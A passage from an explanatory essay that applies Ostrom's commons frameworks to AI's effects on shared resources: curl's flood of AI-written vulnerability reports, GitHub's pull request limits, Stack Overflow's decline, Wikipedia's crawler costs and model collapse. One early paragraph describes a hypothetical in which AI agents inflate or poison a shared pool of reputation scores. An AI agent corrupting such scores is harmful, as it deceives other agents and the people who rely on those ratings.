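| Supply of trained people | Mixed. Employers pay for an expert's time, as for a private good, but a firm that trains beginners can't easily stop rivals from hiring them. | Failure of provision. | Mostly open to any employer. Licensing bodies govern entry to some professions. |

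Attention and trust are easy to confuse because the same act can damage both. Matt's blog post *AI is a Collective Disaster* (2026) uses the example of the British planning system, which lets local people object to new buildings. A long, reasoned letter used to show that somebody had spent time on it. Matt says he could now build an app in an afternoon that reads every application and objects to each in 10,000 words. Officials who cannot keep up stop paying attention, and a homeowner with a serious grievance loses out. If the automated objections stopped, officials would get their time back immediately, but they might take much longer to believe again that a long letter means a serious objection.

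Reliability depends heavily on whether anyone governs the place where people publish. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes open environments where AI agents from different organisations meet without shared rules. In one of its hypothetical cases, an agent checks a stranger's standing in a pool of reputation scores compiled from other agents' reports. Those agents could inflate or poison the scores, and no operator would be responsible for keeping them accurate. A single marketplace that ran its own scores could at least remove the agents that corrupted them.

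The supply of trained people fits the table least well. Wages already ration existing experts, so the main danger is too little training rather than overuse.

### Whether "commons" has become too broad

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who causes it, without any payment. All six resources involve externalities, but so do noisy neighbours and well-kept front gardens. If every externality counted as a commons problem, the term "commons problem" would tell us nothing more than "externality" does.

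This objection has some force. Vaccaro and Beltran (2019), in *What Do We Mean by “the Commons?”*, find that several disciplines use the term almost interchangeably with open access, public goods and common-pool resources. Hardin encouraged this in his Econlib encyclopedia entry, where he advised readers to look for "some sort of commons" whenever a distribution system malfunctions. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig applied the word to things that everyone may enjoy without permission, which is roughly what Ostrom meant by open access. Members of her own school have since complained about looser uses, and *Dangers of Commonism, or Ostrom vs. the Commonizers* defends the commons as an analytical concept against political uses of the word.

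Writing about AI shows the same tendency. Matt puts house prices, heavy cars and the decline of dinner parties in one category with AI. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, is more careful. He notes that copying a dataset does not diminish it, but that the work of curating and hosting it is scarce. Yet he counts data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy as commons partly because each is subtractable in some way that matters for governance, and almost anything would pass that test. Electricity, for example, is subtractable, but a supplier can meter it and cut off customers who don't pay, so it is mostly a private good. The atmosphere that absorbs the power station's emissions is the common-pool resource.

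Gardner and colleagues set a stricter test for a commons dilemma. The units must be subtractable, more than one party must take them, the result must be worse for the users than it could be, and a better joint strategy must be feasible. A feasible strategy must be worth the money and effort it takes, including what it takes to govern it, and existing rules must allow people to adopt it. Reviewers' attention can meet all four conditions, since a project could agree on a limit for submissions. The archive fails the first condition because one person's reading leaves no less for others. General trust probably fails on feasibility, as it is hard to see what agreement could bind everyone who sends a message. It is also not a commons in the sense of a resource with a community and rules, although trust within a particular marketplace or profession may be.

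The classification also supports predictions that the word "externality" alone does not. Limiting the number of submissions should relieve reviewers even if every submission is honest and competent, because reviewers' time is scarce. Limiting the number of honest, competent publishers would do little to make the web more reliable. Blocking crawlers should make a website faster within hours, but should not increase the number of new answers unless it also sends people back to the site. Recovery times should differ too. Reviewers have more time the next week, an archive refills only as fast as people write, and replacing a missing generation of experts takes years of training.

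An economist could reach the same predictions by describing each externality in enough detail. The description would have to include what people use up, whom they can keep out and how quickly the resource renews, which are the facts the classification is based on.

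## Two frameworks for analysing a shared resource, applied to open-source software

The type of good narrows down what can go wrong with a resource, but two groups that share the same type can still fare very differently. Ostrom and her colleagues built two frameworks for describing the other factors that matter. Open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and offer to change, is a useful case for applying them. Since 2025, its maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, have had to deal with a flood of AI-written bug reports and code.

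### The action situation

The Institutional Analysis and Development framework is the older of the two. It centres on the action situation, in which people with particular roles and limited information choose what to do and jointly produce a result. Three sets of conditions shape the action situation. The physical conditions include the type of good and the available technology. The attributes of the community include its history, its shared norms and how alike its members are. The rules-in-use are the rules people actually follow, which may differ from the written ones.

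The action situation produces interactions, which produce outcomes that feed back into the conditions. At Törbel, an owner deciding how many cows to send up the alp had to consider the growth of the grass, the neighbours' opinion and the wintering rule. Too many cows would have thinned the grass for the following summer and might have led the owners to tighten the rule.

The framework separates three levels of choice. At the operational level, people use the resource. At the collective-choice level, they make the rules for using it, and at the constitutional level, they decide who may make those rules and how. Ostrom had seen behaviour change with the setting when she studied California water producers who were overdrawing a groundwater basin. They acted differently in their own association's monthly meetings, in court, and when they lobbied for a special district to replenish the basin.

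The rules were the hardest part to classify. Ostrom's team found 27 boundary rules and 112 choice rules in their case studies, so they sorted the rules into seven types by the part of the action situation that each one affects. The table illustrates these types with curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. From 2019, the curl project paid bounties to people who reported vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) through the website HackerOne.

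| Rule type | What it settles | curl's bounty programme in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Which roles exist | Reporter, and member of the seven-person security team |
| Boundary | Who may enter or leave a role | Anyone who opened a HackerOne account could report. |
| Choice | What people in a role may, must or must not do | Reporters sent in claims, and the team assessed them. |
| Information | What people may know and must disclose | A report stayed private until the team had dealt with it. |
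| Aggregation | How separate decisions combine into one | Three or four team members usually gave a view on each report. |
| Payoff | Who gains or pays what | A genuine vulnerability earned money. A report closed as "not applicable" lowered the sender's reputation score. |
| Scope | Which outcomes are possible | A report could lead to a repair and a numbered entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. |

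### The flood at curl

Williams (2026) points out in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* that every successful system of open collaboration needs a step for accepting or rejecting contributions. Without it, contributors who do more harm than good would ruin the product. For curl's security reports, that step depends on the security team's time, which is a common-pool resource.

By July 2025 the team was receiving about two reports a week, and had recently received eight in one week. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's founder Daniel Stenberg estimated that 20 per cent of that year's reports were AI slop, meaning worthless machine-written text, and that only 5 per cent described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15 per cent in earlier years. About three quarters of the reports were neither obvious slop nor real vulnerabilities, so a filter for obvious machine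 text would have removed only a small part of the load.

An analyst using the framework would look first for a change of rules, but curl's rules had stayed much the same. The main change was technological, since AI had made it easy to write a report that looked serious. AI cannot be the full explanation, though. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their volume of reports had stayed flat or fallen slightly. People could have used the same AI systems to seek bounties from those projects too. Stenberg suspected the bounty was a big part of the problem but admitted he did not know why curl suffered more than others.

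### When checking stops being worthwhile

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose that a report takes two minutes to generate and an hour to check, and that nobody can tell a good report from a bad one without checking it. Let *p* be the share of reports that are valid and *V* the value of a valid report to the project, measured in hours of its own work. Checking is worthwhile on average when *pV* is greater than 1, or

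*p* > 1/*V*.

If a valid report is worth 20 hours, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 5 per cent are valid. That threshold is 10 per cent if a valid report is worth 10 hours, and 2 per cent if it is worth 50.

The two minutes do not appear in this formula because they matter only to the sender. Suppose the bounty is worth ten hours of the sender's time. Two minutes is a thirtieth of an hour, so sending a report is worthwhile for the sender whenever its chance of being valid exceeds 1 in 300, or about 0.3 per cent. If the same report took five hours to write by hand, the chance would have to exceed 50 per cent. The effort of writing used to deter weak reports. Now any report with a chance between 0.3 and 5 per cent benefits its sender but is a net loss to the project, which is the same conflict as on Hardin's pasture.

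A project can try to close the gap by changing the payoffs. If it drops the bounty, and public credit for a discovery is worth only half an hour to the sender, the sender's limit rises to about 6.7 per cent, slightly above the project's 5. If it keeps the bounty but charges a deposit worth one hour, refundable if the report is valid, the limit rises to about 9.4 per cent. People suggested a fee to Stenberg. He thought it would probably slow the flood of reports but seemed hostile for a project that wants to be open, and curl had no means of collecting it.

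Stenberg's figures for checking are higher than the example's. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. With 5 per cent of reports valid, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours for every real vulnerability it found. Finding a serious flaw in curl, which has 30 billion installations, may well be worth that much work to the public. But the team has to do it, and Stenberg wrote that some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl. Checking can therefore remain worthwhile for the public long after it has become a bad use of the team's time.

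### What each response changed

Stenberg tried several remedies before giving up the bounty. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he added a form that asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting that they had used it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also shamed them in public, which helped somewhat. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after paying for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and curl's disclosure policy now rules out rewards.

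The slop then stopped, but maintainers still had many reports to review. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that almost every one involved AI. About 15 or 16 per cent were again real vulnerabilities, and many more described ordinary bugs. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

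The figures don't show how much of the improvement in quality was due to the payoff rule, because other things changed at about the same time. In February curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and in March it moved back, while AI tools were getting better at finding real flaws.

GitHub, the website where curl and many other projects keep their code, changed its rules over the same period. Merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project has accepted, rose from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026). Because projects accepted these changes, the growth cannot all be junk. But GitHub notes in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that a human still takes about as long as before to review a pull request.

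In February 2026 GitHub (2026) let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who already have permission to change the code. In June it let projects cap how many pull requests each outsider could have open, and then let them restrict bug reports to collaborators.

| Response | Rule type changed | What followed, or what it allows |
|---|---|---|
| curl asks reporters to declare AI use | Information | Reporters soon stopped admitting it. |
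| curl bans senders of slop | Boundary | Banned people could return under new accounts. |
| curl ends rewards | Payoff | Slop stopped being a problem, but volume doubled. |
| curl accepts no vulnerability reports in July 2026 | Choice | Maintainers got a rest, but the flood continued into the autumn. |
| curl handles less serious vulnerabilities in public from 26 October 2026 | Information and position | Anyone can help assess them, and attackers also see them earlier. |
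| curl raises its standard for calling a bug a vulnerability | Scope | More reports lead to a repair without a CVE entry. |
| GitHub offers pull requests for collaborators only | Boundary | One critic said this would keep newcomers out of open source. |
| GitHub offers a cap on each outsider's open pull requests | Choice | Some maintainers say they can cope with the queue again. |
| GitHub lets projects exempt trusted outsiders from the cap | Position | There is now a role between stranger and collaborator. |

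The evidence for GitHub's cap is thin, consisting mainly of favourable comments from maintainers GitHub selected. The cap also does not count draft pull requests or stop a person from sending one request to each of a hundred projects. GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) describes a partial remedy from August, which lets an organisation set one limit for all its projects. This changes both the rule and who makes it, so it belongs at the collective-choice level. The cap remains optional, and GitHub, as the site's owner, decides which options exist, a role similar to a constitution's.

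None of these responses changed the aggregation rule. Although outsiders can now argue publicly about how serious a curl vulnerability is, the maintainers still decide. But an outside body limits how far they can change curl's scope rule. Curl may assign its own CVE numbers, but a reporter who is refused one can appeal to MITRE, which rules on such disputes. The first appeal against curl began in February 2026, and MITRE sided with the project in June. Stenberg wrote that the team had considered dismissing every minor vulnerability, but that someone else would then issue the numbers.

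Curl first tried to get rid of bad reports by asking about AI use and banning offenders. Its later responses, closing for July and sharing the assessment in public, address the problem of too many reports, including good ones. By mid-2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day. At 1.5 to 12 hours each, seven reports a week would take 10.5 to 84 hours, and many of the reports described something that needed fixing. This fits the prediction that honest and competent submissions can exhaust reviewers too.

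An analyst with the table of seven rules could have described curl accurately in July 2025 without foreseeing any of this. Ostrom distinguished between frameworks, theories and models. A framework lists the variables worth examining, a theory picks out the ones that matter and explains how they are related, and a model adds precise assumptions. The break-even calculation is a small model. It predicts that ending the bounty would discourage weak reports, but it would not have predicted the rise in good ones, because it assumes the quality of AI-written reports is fixed. The framework would at least have prompted the analyst to look at technology.

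### The social-ecological systems framework

Ostrom's second framework, published in *Science* in 2009, gives more attention to the resource itself. It has four main components: the resource system (such as a fishery), the resource units (such as fish), the users and the governance system. Together these produce interactions and outcomes, and the wider economic and political setting and neighbouring ecosystems affect them all. Each component breaks down into more specific variables, so that researchers studying a forest and a fishery can record comparable facts.

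The framework also comes closer to a theory, because Ostrom linked ten of its variables to whether users organise themselves. She reasoned that users organise when most of them expect the benefits to outweigh the burden of making and keeping rules. Four of the ten variables concern the resource. Moderate size, predictable behaviour and units that stay in one place all make organising more likely. So does moderate productivity, because users have little reason to organise while the resource is plentiful or once it is exhausted. Five concern the users: how many there are, whether they have leaders, whether they share norms of trust and reciprocity, how well they understand the system and how much they depend on it. The last is whether they are free to make their own rules.

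At curl, the resource system is the security team's capacity for work, and the resource units are hours spent checking reports. Those hours are clearly scarce, but the project has not collapsed, and Ostrom reasoned that people organise under these conditions. Predictability is poor because the incoming reports went from mostly worthless to mostly useful within months.

Ostrom's variables about users lead to opposite conclusions depending on who counts as a user. The security team has only seven members and a leader of nearly thirty years' standing. Its members know the code, care about it and make their own rules. On nearly every variable they should find it easy to organise, and they changed their rules several times in a year. The people who send reports are the appropriators, because they use up the team's hours. Most of them have never reported anything to curl before. They often use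 pseudonyms, have no leader and can take their reports to another project. The variables suggest that they will not organise at all.

In a fishing village, the people who make the rules usually also take the fish and suffer when there are fewer. At curl, the people who write the rules bear nearly all the harm from overuse, and those who cause it have no vote. Curl's rules therefore look more like those of an owner managing visitors than a contract among herders. They aren't necessarily unfair, since volunteers may refuse unpaid work. But curl is weak evidence for self-government among users, even where its new rules succeed.

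### Whether an AI agent is an actor

Both frameworks assume that whoever acts also has something to gain or lose. When a person tells an AI agent to look for vulnerabilities, the agent may choose where to look and write the report, but the person receives any bounty or ban. GitHub's cap reflects this by counting an AI agent's pull requests towards the limit of the user it works for. This works only if GitHub can connect the agent's account to that user.

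Counting actors also becomes less informative. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg describes how another maintainer enrolled curl in a free scanning service from Anthropic, an AI company. In November a single automated email listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The team agreed that five were vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs, and the last was so wrong that the suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. The service had found 41 real problems, but this one "reporter" had given the team months of work at the 2025 rate.

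Stenberg also in effect took on two roles that are usually separate, reporting the problems and helping to check them. He entered the findings in curl's public tracker himself, over several days so as not to overwhelm his colleagues. By then the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had paid for in almost seven years.

Agents that share a model may not make independent choices either. Stenberg noticed that different people now sent reports that matched down to small details, and a maintainer of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, complained of nearly identical submissions. Ten people who each spent a weekend reading code would probably find different things, but if all ten ask similar AI systems the same question, the maintainers may have to check ten reports for little more than one discovery.

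Describing two linked action situations can keep the framework useful. In the first, a principal decides what to ask of an agent, and in the second, the agent deals with the project. Ending a bounty works only through the first situation, by giving the principal less reason to send the agent. A cap on open pull requests works directly on the second, whatever the principal wants, provided that the agent cannot open another account.

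## Public knowledge on the web

The answers on a programming site and the articles in Wikipedia are public goods to their readers, and they exist because volunteers wrote them. Researchers call such resources, together with the communities and rules behind them, knowledge commons. Hess and Ostrom gathered much of the early work in their 2007 book *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, which used the Institutional Analysis and Development framework to study libraries, journals and software. The legal scholars Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg then adapted that framework, and their version has the same name as their 2014 collection, *Governing Knowledge Commons*.

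Their main change concerns production. The grass at Törbel grew whether or not the cattle owners held their yearly meeting, so the rules could focus on who grazed it. People have to produce an encyclopedia before anyone can share it, so its rules must attract and keep contributors as well as restrain users. The resource and the community also shape each other, because people join for the resource and then change it. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) cites Madison's observation that the Wikipedia community is an important product of Wikipedia.

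AI can interrupt the production of public knowledge through a cycle. Volunteers publish text, and AI developers train models on it. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stack Overflow and its sister sites supplied about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia to The Pile, a widely used training collection. People then ask a model instead of visiting the site, and some of them would have become contributors. Later readers and models are left with an older archive. The researcher Dario Taraborelli described an early form of this cycle in 2015 as a "paradox of reuse".

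The step from visiting to contributing is the least certain. Most visitors never write anything, so a site could lose many readers but few authors.

### What happened at Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask and answer questions and vote on the results. Posting was already declining before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so simply comparing activity before and after the release would overstate ChatGPT's effect. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs therefore compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the ChatGPT of the time was less useful. Within six months of the release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative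 to the others.

The fall has since become much larger. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, followed questions about 30 programming languages until November 2025. By then the number of questions was about 80 per cent below the level projected from the earlier trend. They also had an AI model sort a daily sample of 30 Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions made up 33.5 per cent on average before ChatGPT and 6.7 per cent three years after its release. The share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 53.8 per cent.

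These are shares of a shrinking total. Suppose that programmers once asked 100 questions a week, including 33.5 basic and 15 advanced ones. An 80 per cent fall leaves 20 questions, of which about 1.3 are basic and 10.8 advanced. Basic questions have fallen by 96 per cent and advanced ones by 28 per cent. This estimate is rough because it combines shares for Python with a fall across all 30 languages. The site has probably lost hard questions too, but far fewer than basic ones.

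The difficulty ratings also deserve some caution. Four trained people rated 324 questions, and all agreed on only 124. Han and colleagues checked the AI model against those 124, which were presumably the easiest to rate. A second measure, the number of branches and loops in the code people posted, rose by only about 5 per cent across 13 languages. Both measures moved in the same direction, but the second suggests a smaller change.

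Han and colleagues conclude that the loss of easy questions is concentrated in subjects with plenty of existing text for models to learn from, but their comparison of common and rare tags (the labels users attach to questions) is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The weekly decline in the share of basic questions steepened by 0.13 percentage points among the most common tags and by 0.11 points among the rarest, though the second change was not statistically significant. The two figures are nearly equal, and the second was likely to be imprecise because the rarest tags account for only about 0.2 per cent of all tag use. The comparison between languages supports the conclusion better, since questions fell faster in languages that already had more of them.

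Losing basic questions can matter because new software brings new ones that the archive hasn't answered. Many of the lost questions were probably near-duplicates, and a programmer who gets an instant answer from a model is better off. But when the first thousand users of a new programming library ask a model for help in private, nobody else sees which answers worked. In the stock-and-flow equation, the stock of old answers remains, but additions have fallen while software keeps going out of date.

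### Contributors who arrive and contributors who leave

AI can also help people contribute. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026), Kim, Vitale and colleagues sorted Stack Overflow's users by what they had posted in the year before ChatGPT's release. The "consumers" had written at least ten posts, at least 80 per cent of them questions. In the year after the release, the average consumer asked fewer questions and posted more answers, and those answers became more similar to ChatGPT's. Kim and colleagues suggest that some people labelled free-riders had already been willing to help but lacked the knowledge or confidence.

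The share of consumers' answers that askers accepted fell by 2 percentage points at the release, while the share for established answerers rose by about 2.3 points.

The average also doesn't show that fewer people were answering. In the year before ChatGPT, 7,308 consumers answered at least one question. In the year after, 3,413 did, and only 611 of those had not answered before. Much of the rise in the average came from occasional answerers leaving while more active ones stayed. Some turnover would have happened anyway, and the 611 newcomers fit the idea of a lower barrier. But they are few, and the data end in November 2023, when AI systems were far weaker than they are now.

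When some users leave, others may follow. To test what keeps people involved, Wachs and colleagues gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions between June and October 2022. Among the 22,856 users in the experiment, 18.4 per cent of those who received an upvote answered somebody else's question within four weeks, compared with 16.3 per cent of the rest. The difference was still significant after twelve weeks. Part of the effect came from visibility, because an upvote moved the question up the list, where more people saw it. The question was then more likely to get an answer, which made the asker more likely to help others.

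A site that loses answerers therefore also loses some of what turns askers into answerers. Suppose AI directly draws away 20 of 100 contributors, and each departure leads on average to another *r* departures. The total loss is

20 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 20/(1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.3, the site loses about 29 contributors, and if *r* is 0.5, it loses 40. The experiment suggests that *r* is above zero but does not estimate it.

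Reddit, a site made up of many discussion communities, is the main counterexample. Wachs and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gordon Burtch and colleagues, who found no comparable fall in Reddit's programming communities and noted the stronger social ties there. People who come partly for the company still have a reason to come when a model can answer their question. Google may also be sending them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, cite a study in which Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after exposure to Google's AI summaries, which link to Reddit unusually often. (Some of Stack Overflow's missing exchanges may also have moved to private chat groups and company forums, where researchers can't count them.)

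AI could also end a community by doing its work well. Suppose volunteers meet on a website to transcribe old parish registers, and AI then lets each of them do the job alone. The registers might get transcribed faster, but if Madison is right that the community is one of the products, a count of finished pages would not include part of the loss.

### Wikipedia's readers

Wikipedia carries no advertising and depends on donations and volunteer editors (Pew Research Center, 2026). Its host, the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation, has warned that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

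Wikipedia's human page views from March to August 2025 were 8 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. Arriving at that figure took some investigation, because a surge of apparent readers from Brazil turned out to be bots. An essay in The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, cites an outside estimate that monthly visits fell by 23 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Its author thinks AI is speeding up the decline but doubts that AI summaries are the main reason for it, and thinks younger people have stopped looking things up in encyclopedias.

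Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tried to isolate the part of AI's effect that comes from Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above the search results. Google began showing these to everyone in the United States in May 2024 but did not begin adding them to ordinary searches in the European Union until early 2025. The researchers therefore compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with search visits to the same articles in German and French.

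In Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's data, average monthly search visits per English article fell from 4,222 before the change to 3,559 after it, or by 15.7 per cent. Visits to the German versions fell from 624 to 557, or by 10.8 per cent. English articles kept 0.843 of their visits and German ones 0.892. The ratio of these is about 0.945, so English visits fell by about 5.5 per cent relative to German ones. The same comparison with the French versions gives 4.8 per cent. The researchers estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

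Only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole effect fell on those readers, their search visits dropped by 12 to 14 per cent, although Google was extending the summaries to other countries during the same months. But German Wikipedia's decline was more than two thirds as large as the English one, even though there were no default summaries in German. Some of that decline may be seasonal, because the "before" months ran from December to April. The rest supports the essayist's view that something broader is happening. Google disputes the measure of referrals (Southern, 2026, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*).

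These figures all measure readership. Song and colleagues, summarizing earlier studies, describe AI's effect on Wikipedia editing as muted. There is therefore good evidence that fewer visits lead to fewer contributions at Stack Overflow, but rather little at Wikipedia. The sites differ in that asking a question is itself a contribution to Stack Overflow, while looking up an article adds nothing to Wikipedia. Any loss of Wikipedia editors would come later, because people who never visited the site would never have started editing it.

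### The cost of crawlers

While human visits fell, automated ones rose. Bots made more than 88 billion page views on Wikipedia in 2025, according to Pew Research Center. Bots cost more to serve than people do. Human readers tend to want the same popular pages, which the Wikimedia Foundation caches close to them. Crawlers request everything, including obscure pages that only the main data centres hold. In its slides *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, the Foundation attributes 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic to bots. On those figures, a bot's page view generates about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

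Wikimedia Commons, the Wikimedia Foundation's media library, holds 144 million files, as Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*. The bandwidth used to download multimedia grew by 50 per cent from January 2024 to early 2025, mainly because of scrapers, according to The Star's *How AI scraper bots are putting Wikipedia under strain* (2025).

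This part of the problem resembles Hardin's pasture because server capacity is subtractable, and it is also the easiest part to govern. In March 2026 the Foundation announced limits on how many automated requests each user of its data interfaces may make (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Add support for new global API limits*, 2026). These limits protect the servers but don't encourage people to write articles.

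### AI text and the Korean experiment

Wikipedia's editors also have to deal with the AI-written text that people add. English Wikipedia allows such text only under narrow conditions, runs a clean-up project and lets administrators quickly delete AI-written pages that nobody reviewed before posting. Williams describes the policy as a ban on nearly all AI-assisted contributions. Each language edition makes its own rules, however, and the Korean edition chose a different approach.

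Korean Wikipedia has about a tenth as many articles as the English edition but only 2.5 per cent as many active contributors, by one editor's estimate. In spring 2025 a Korean editor, with funding and advice from Wikimedia Korea, released WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model to translate English articles and keeps their links and citations working. Song and colleagues studied its first ten months. Only 55 editors used it, nearly 80 per cent of whom had already made more than 1,000 edits. They produced 11.1 per cent of new articles and 27 per cent of all added text.

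Reviewing did not keep pace. Some users checked each translation against the original, while others published immediately and planned to check later. One editor counted 3,366 articles waiting for review. The community set up a separate list for WikiVault's articles and a team to work through it. When the backlog persisted, editors debated it in their public forum and, on 23 February 2026, introduced a daily limit for each user.

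Several of Ostrom's principles apply here. The software tags every edit made with WikiVault, so other editors can see who is producing what. The people who set the limit also write and review articles, unlike most of the people who send reports to curl. The developers did skip collective choice at first, releasing the tool before announcing it widely because they expected a debate about AI in the abstract to be exhausting, but the release gave the later debate something concrete to discuss.

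The tool's translations also give Korean readers English editors' decisions about what matters and how to describe it. Some Korean editors worried that their edition would come to mirror the English one, and in response they organised events to write about Korean subjects. Song and colleagues found no overall fall in text about subjects that English Wikipedia lacks, but 55 users are too few to show what would happen if everybody translated this way. The study did not measure whether the new articles were accurate.

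### When models train on model output

If people publish less and AI publishes more, future models will train partly on the output of earlier ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on human text, trained a second on the first one's output, and continued in this way. In what they called model collapse, rare material disappeared first, and after several generations the text was close to nonsense.

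The basic cause is sampling. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model that reproduces this rate exactly writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, the disease will be missing from the successor's training data and from the text it writes in turn. Common facts are almost never lost this way, so each generation of models covers a slightly narrower range of facts than the last.

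That calculation assumes that each generation's output replaces all earlier text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens when developers keep the old data and add the new. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. With accumulation, generation *n*'s batch is only 1/*n* of the total and adds 1/*n*² to the error. The sum

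1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …

never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Experiments with text, images and molecules gave the same picture. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found only minor damage when they kept 10 per cent of the original data.

Synthetic text can cause problems even when developers keep human data in the training set. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argued in *Strong Model Collapse* that even a small fixed share of synthetic text can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Their result concerns unfiltered text, but developers can discard bad output, for instance by running generated code to see whether it works.

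The cycle is therefore unlikely to end in total collapse, because the old human text still exists and developers have good reason to keep it. But an archive from 2022 contains nothing about software released in 2026. Somebody has to find and record the new facts, whether by asking in public, reading the manual or having an AI system run tests. Running tests works well for code but poorly for subjects such as the history of a village that nobody has written about.

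### Closing the archive

Website owners used to welcome crawlers. Belson and Rhea explain in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* that a search engine copied a page and then sent readers to it, whereas an AI system can copy the page and answer the reader itself. Owners who get no visitors in return have less reason to keep their sites open.

Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, distinguish two ways open material is being closed off. AI firms engage in "extractive enclosure" when they treat public knowledge as free raw material and secure the best sources for themselves, for example through exclusive licences. Rights holders respond with "defensive enclosure", which includes blocking, lawsuits and licences of their own. The traditional defence is robots.txt, a file in which site owners state which pages crawlers may visit. Compliance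 is voluntary, and Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite a report that 30 per cent of scrapes ignore the file.

Stronger barriers also keep out legitimate visitors. A login that stops a disguised crawler also stops a student or an archivist. An exclusive licence gives one AI firm access and shuts out its smaller rivals and university researchers, who did no harm to the site. A non-exclusive licence at least allows other buyers. Contributors may also withdraw. Wachs and colleagues cite a study of the photography site Unsplash, where people uploaded less and left at higher rates after their pictures appeared in an AI training dataset.

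Each decision to restrict access can make sense for the owner, even if many such decisions together harm everyone. Chua and Kaplan (2026) write in *Commons Ground* that newsrooms have real incentives to guard their information, and Chua admits that she would do the same if she had a newsroom to protect. They want shared technical standards so that publishers can exchange material and get paid for it, but concede that the standards wouldn't improve anyone's finances in the first year.

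Williams thinks enclosure describes the whole situation better than overgrazing does. Between about 1600 and 1800, English landowners turned common land into private property, and villagers lost their grazing rights and the way of life built around them. The pastures had not collapsed from overuse. Williams argues that AI now makes it possible to turn shared knowledge into private wealth on a similar scale, while large numbers of poor submissions wear down the communities that produced it. He contrasts the trillions of dollars that AI companies hope to earn with the low billions creators have received, mostly from one settlement with book authors.

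He admits that the comparison fails in some ways. A hedge kept the villagers' cows out, but training a model leaves the original text in place. AI also gives something back, including new mathematics. His financial comparison is less fair because it sets money already paid against revenue that companies only hope to earn.

Copying doesn't use up an archive, so a quota, the natural remedy for overgrazing, would do little to protect it. Enclosure is the better parallel in that respect, and Williams also draws attention to who owns the gains, which the pasture model leaves out. But "enclosure" covers two processes that need different remedies. At Unsplash, people apparently left because they objected to the use of their work, and a fairer deal might have kept them. At Stack Overflow, the steepest losses were in the easy questions that a model answers well. This suggests that most people left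 because the model was more convenient, so paying Stack Overflow for its archive would not bring those questions back.

### What a proportional contribution would be

In the 2010 review of Ostrom's principles, matching benefits to contributions had the strongest association with success, though this finding rests on few cases. In its version of the principles for shared data, the Mozilla Foundation asks for rules under which people benefit from contributing resources. An irrigator's share of the upkeep can be based on the area he waters, but it is less obvious what to measure when setting an AI company's share.

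One way to measure crawlers' use of Wikipedia is by the load they put on its servers. The Wikimedia Foundation now charges companies such as Google and Meta and slows down some scrapers, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). A charge based on page views would undercharge crawlers, since their views cost more to serve than those of human readers. A charge based on the cost of serving them would be proportional in Ostrom's sense, but only with respect to server upkeep.

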